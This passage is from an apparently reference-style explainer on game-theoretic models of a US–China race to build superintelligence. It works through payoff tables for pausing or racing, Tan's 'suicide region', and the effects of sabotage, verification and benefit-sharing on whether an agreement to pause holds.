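- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, while the rival races to overtake it.

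If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence later, at no risk. The model therefore assumes that a pause makes superintelligence safe, which MIRI thinks might take decades. In practice, *σ* measures how much luck decides which state wins. Roussel and colleagues also describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always builds it.

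The paper bases the 15 percent risk on surveys that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to end in disaster, not how much a race would add to that danger. It is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### A simplified example

This example is this reference's own arithmetic, not a result from the paper. Let *W* = 1, so a safe loss is worth 0, and let racing carry a risk *r* of 0.15 if the racer wins. The leader wins with probability 0.7 if both states race or both pause, 0.4 if it alone pauses, and 0.9 if it alone races. These probabilities are close to those in the full model for a small lead and *σ* of about 0.12.

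If both race, for instance, the leader has a 0.7 × 0.85 chance of a safe win and both states face a 0.15 chance of catastrophe, so the leader's payoff is 0.595 − 0.15*C*. The table below lists the leader's payoff first.

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Only the leader races | 0.63, −0.035 | 0.36, −0.305 | 0.225, −0.44 |
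| Only the rival races | 0.31, 0.42 | 0.13, 0.24 | 0.04, 0.15 |
| Both race | 0.445, 0.105 | 0.145, −0.195 | −0.005, −0.345 |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |

At *C* = 1 both states race, though both would be better off if they both paused. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma because the leader would pause if it could count on the rival to do the same, getting 0.70 by pausing rather than 0.63 by racing. The rival would still race, because it gets 0.42 by racing past a paused leader and only 0.30 by pausing too. Racing is the better choice for both states, whatever the other does, only when *C* is below about 0.48.

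At *C* = 3, neither state wants to switch first, whether both are racing or both are pausing. Diplomacy could determine whether they race or pause, since a state that trusts the other to pause has no reason to race. At *C* = 4, the leader pauses whatever the rival does, and the rival then does better by pausing too.

To find where the leader becomes willing to pause alone, let *p* be its chance of winning if both race and *q* its chance if only the rival races. Pausing is better when

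*q* − (1 − *q*) × *r* × *C* > (1 − *r*) × *p* − *r* × *C*.

Adding *r* × *C* to both sides and rearranging gives the threshold

*C* = ((1 − *r*) × *p* − *q*) / (*r* × *q*).

With *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.15, the leader's threshold is 3.25. It falls to about 0.48 if the rival is sure to pause, so a reliable promise from the rival lowers the cost at which the leader should stop by a factor of nearly seven.

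The risk of a catastrophe matters as much as its severity. At *r* = 0.05 the leader pauses alone only if *C* is above 13.25, while at *r* = 0.3 the threshold is 0.75. At *r* = 0.5 pausing is better whatever the value of *C*, because racing gives the leader only a 35 percent chance of a safe win and pausing gives it 40 percent. Two officials could agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still make opposite choices because they disagree about how likely it is.

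### What a larger lead does

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the rival less willing. In the next table, *r* stays at 0.15. The three probabilities are the leader's chances of winning if both states make the same choice, if only the leader pauses, and if only the leader races.

| Leader's chances | Leader pauses even if the rival races | Leader pauses if the rival does | Rival pauses if the leader does |
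|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | *C* above 21.7 | *C* above 1.96 | *C* above 1.96 |
| 0.5, 0.22, 0.78 | *C* above about 6 | *C* above 1.4 | *C* above 1.4 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 | *C* above 3.25 | *C* above 0.48 | *C* above 2.3 |
| 0.9, 0.72, 0.97 | *C* above 0.4 | Always | *C* above 3.3 |

The first two rows both describe evenly matched states, but racing alone helps much more in the first. In the lower three rows, racing alone has about the same effect on the odds, so comparing them shows the effect of the lead.

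Evenly matched states find it hardest to stop alone but easiest to keep an agreement once they have one. When the lead is large, the leader can pause at *C* = 1, but the rival races to overtake it, an outcome called Subversion. Chip controls alone do not end this situation because the rival's threshold rises as the gap widens, as the last column shows.

If the rival stole the leader's model, as Aschenbrenner fears, the two states would move from the bottom row towards parity, where the leader should continue its pause alone only if *C* is much higher.

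Sharing the benefits of superintelligence works better on the rival. In the example with the smaller lead, the rival's threshold for keeping a mutual pause is (10/3) × *W* − 1. At *C* = 1, a mutual pause becomes stable once *W* falls below 0.6, which is when the loser gets more than 40 percent of what a safe win is worth. But the loser would have to believe the promise, as with Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

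### When shared ruin does not deter

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. According to Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, states may race to deploy AGI however terrible a catastrophe would be. The first state to deploy pays an investment *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which has probability *π*. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer ruin *D*. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

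leader: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

Leading is better than following whenever *π* × *V* > *I*. The ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison.

For example, let *π* = 0.85, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10. A state that fears coming second deploys once the prize exceeds 1.18, but its expected payoff is positive only when the prize exceeds 2.94. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the state still deploys above 1.18, but the prize must now exceed 18.8 for its expected payoff to be positive. Greater danger therefore does not slow the race, but makes it self-destructive over a much wider range of prizes.

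The two papers disagree because Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Under that assumption, restraint cannot make the world safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint can help because the state that pauses may still win and build a safe superintelligence, or the other state may pause too.

The worked example produces the same cancellation if a state that pauses alone has no chance of winning. With *q* = 0, racing is worth (1 − *r*) × *p* − *r* × *C* and pausing is worth −*r* × *C*, so racing is better at any *C*. A mutual pause can still be stable. If evenly matched states both know that a lone racer is certain to win, each prefers to keep the pause when *C* is above about 2.3. The cancellation is therefore a strong argument against pausing alone but a weak one against an agreement to pause. Tan thinks voluntary pauses would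 fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but this view rests on a comparison between leading and following, which leaves out the case where both states wait.

If a leader's safety work takes much longer than its lead, *q* is practically zero.

In Tan's model, a state has more reason to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With *D* = 10, deploying first then prevents an expected loss of 1, which covers the whole investment, so the state would deploy however small the prize. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. A disaster that alarmed everyone could even speed up the race, because it would give each side more reason to keep the technology from rivals it considers less careful.

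OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the months after the attack on Hugging Face, which does not fit this prediction well. But they are companies, and their pauses lasted only weeks, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

Tan would change the payoffs by making developers put up a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate, or by sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 37.5 percent of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. An equal split would remove any reason to be first. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin to have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but thinks that smaller deposits would still help.

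### Where the five positions fit

None of the five positions gives a full set of values for these models, but each implies some of them.

| Position | Implied values | What the simplified model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| National project | *W* near 1; a state that falls behind has almost no chance; *r* low if the leader has time for safety | Race first, and pause only with a large lead |
| Entente | *W* high; *r* perhaps 10 percent; chip controls widen the gap | The leader can pause more safely, but China is less likely to join |
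| MAIM | *W* near 1; *r* above one half in a full-speed recursion | A state that believes this should pause without any threat |
| Pacing | *r* high at full speed and much lower after a year or two more work | No answer, because the model has no middle option |
| Halt | *r* near 1 for MIRI; a lower *r* with a very high *C* for many who signed the Statement | Pause together; pausing alone helps only if the state could still win |

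For MIRI, the case *r* = 1 shows why every country has to stop. A state that pauses alone with no chance of winning gets −*C*, the same as if it had raced.

If the estimated risk is lower, the choice depends on what China does. When *r* is 0.1, *C* is 5 and the leader's chances are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the United States should pause if China keeps the pause too, but race if China races.

Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state continues development but spends more on safety. They expect it to be the best option only under very specific conditions. Suppose that while its rival races, the leader can pace its work so that its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and its own risk falls from 15 to 5 percent. At *C* = 3, pacing is worth 0.30, compared with 0.145 for racing and 0.13 for pausing. These numbers favour Amodei, but they depend on a modest delay bringing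 a large gain in safety, which his critics dispute.

### What the model leaves out

**Sabotage** would change the chances of winning. At *C* = 1 the rival races because racing alone gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. If the leader could cut that chance to 43 percent by threatening the rival's data centres, a mutual pause would become stable. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The prospect of new superweapons or a pre-emptive strike makes that rivalry less stable, while shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

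*Verification* could also reduce what a state gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning. Inspections and controls built into chips would help by making it hard to build a large lead in secret. Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that each state either pauses or races, and leaves out the possibility of a state announcing a pause and continuing to work.

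Gan's model includes such cheating. In its main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret breakout in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. However, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most the two countries would willingly pay for. An agreement can therefore deter a government that calculates as the model assumes and still offer poor protection against one that does not.

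A government that wants to pause also has to make private companies stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that contests at home, such as the four-year presidential election cycle, can lead politicians to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. More competitors probably make restraint harder too, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The two governments may also disagree about *C*. In the simplified example, suppose American leaders think *C* is 4 and Chinese leaders think it is 1. The United States pauses whatever China does, and China races. By its own estimate, the United States gets 0.04 instead of the 0.70 it would get from a mutual pause. Convincing only one government of the danger can therefore produce Subversion even without a large lead.

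Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of *C* is rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and little of it concerns Chinese leaders. It mainly shows that more people consider a catastrophe possible, which is a change in *r*. The model keeps *r* at 15 percent, so the paper may underestimate how much growing alarm could help an agreement if Beijing came to share that alarm.
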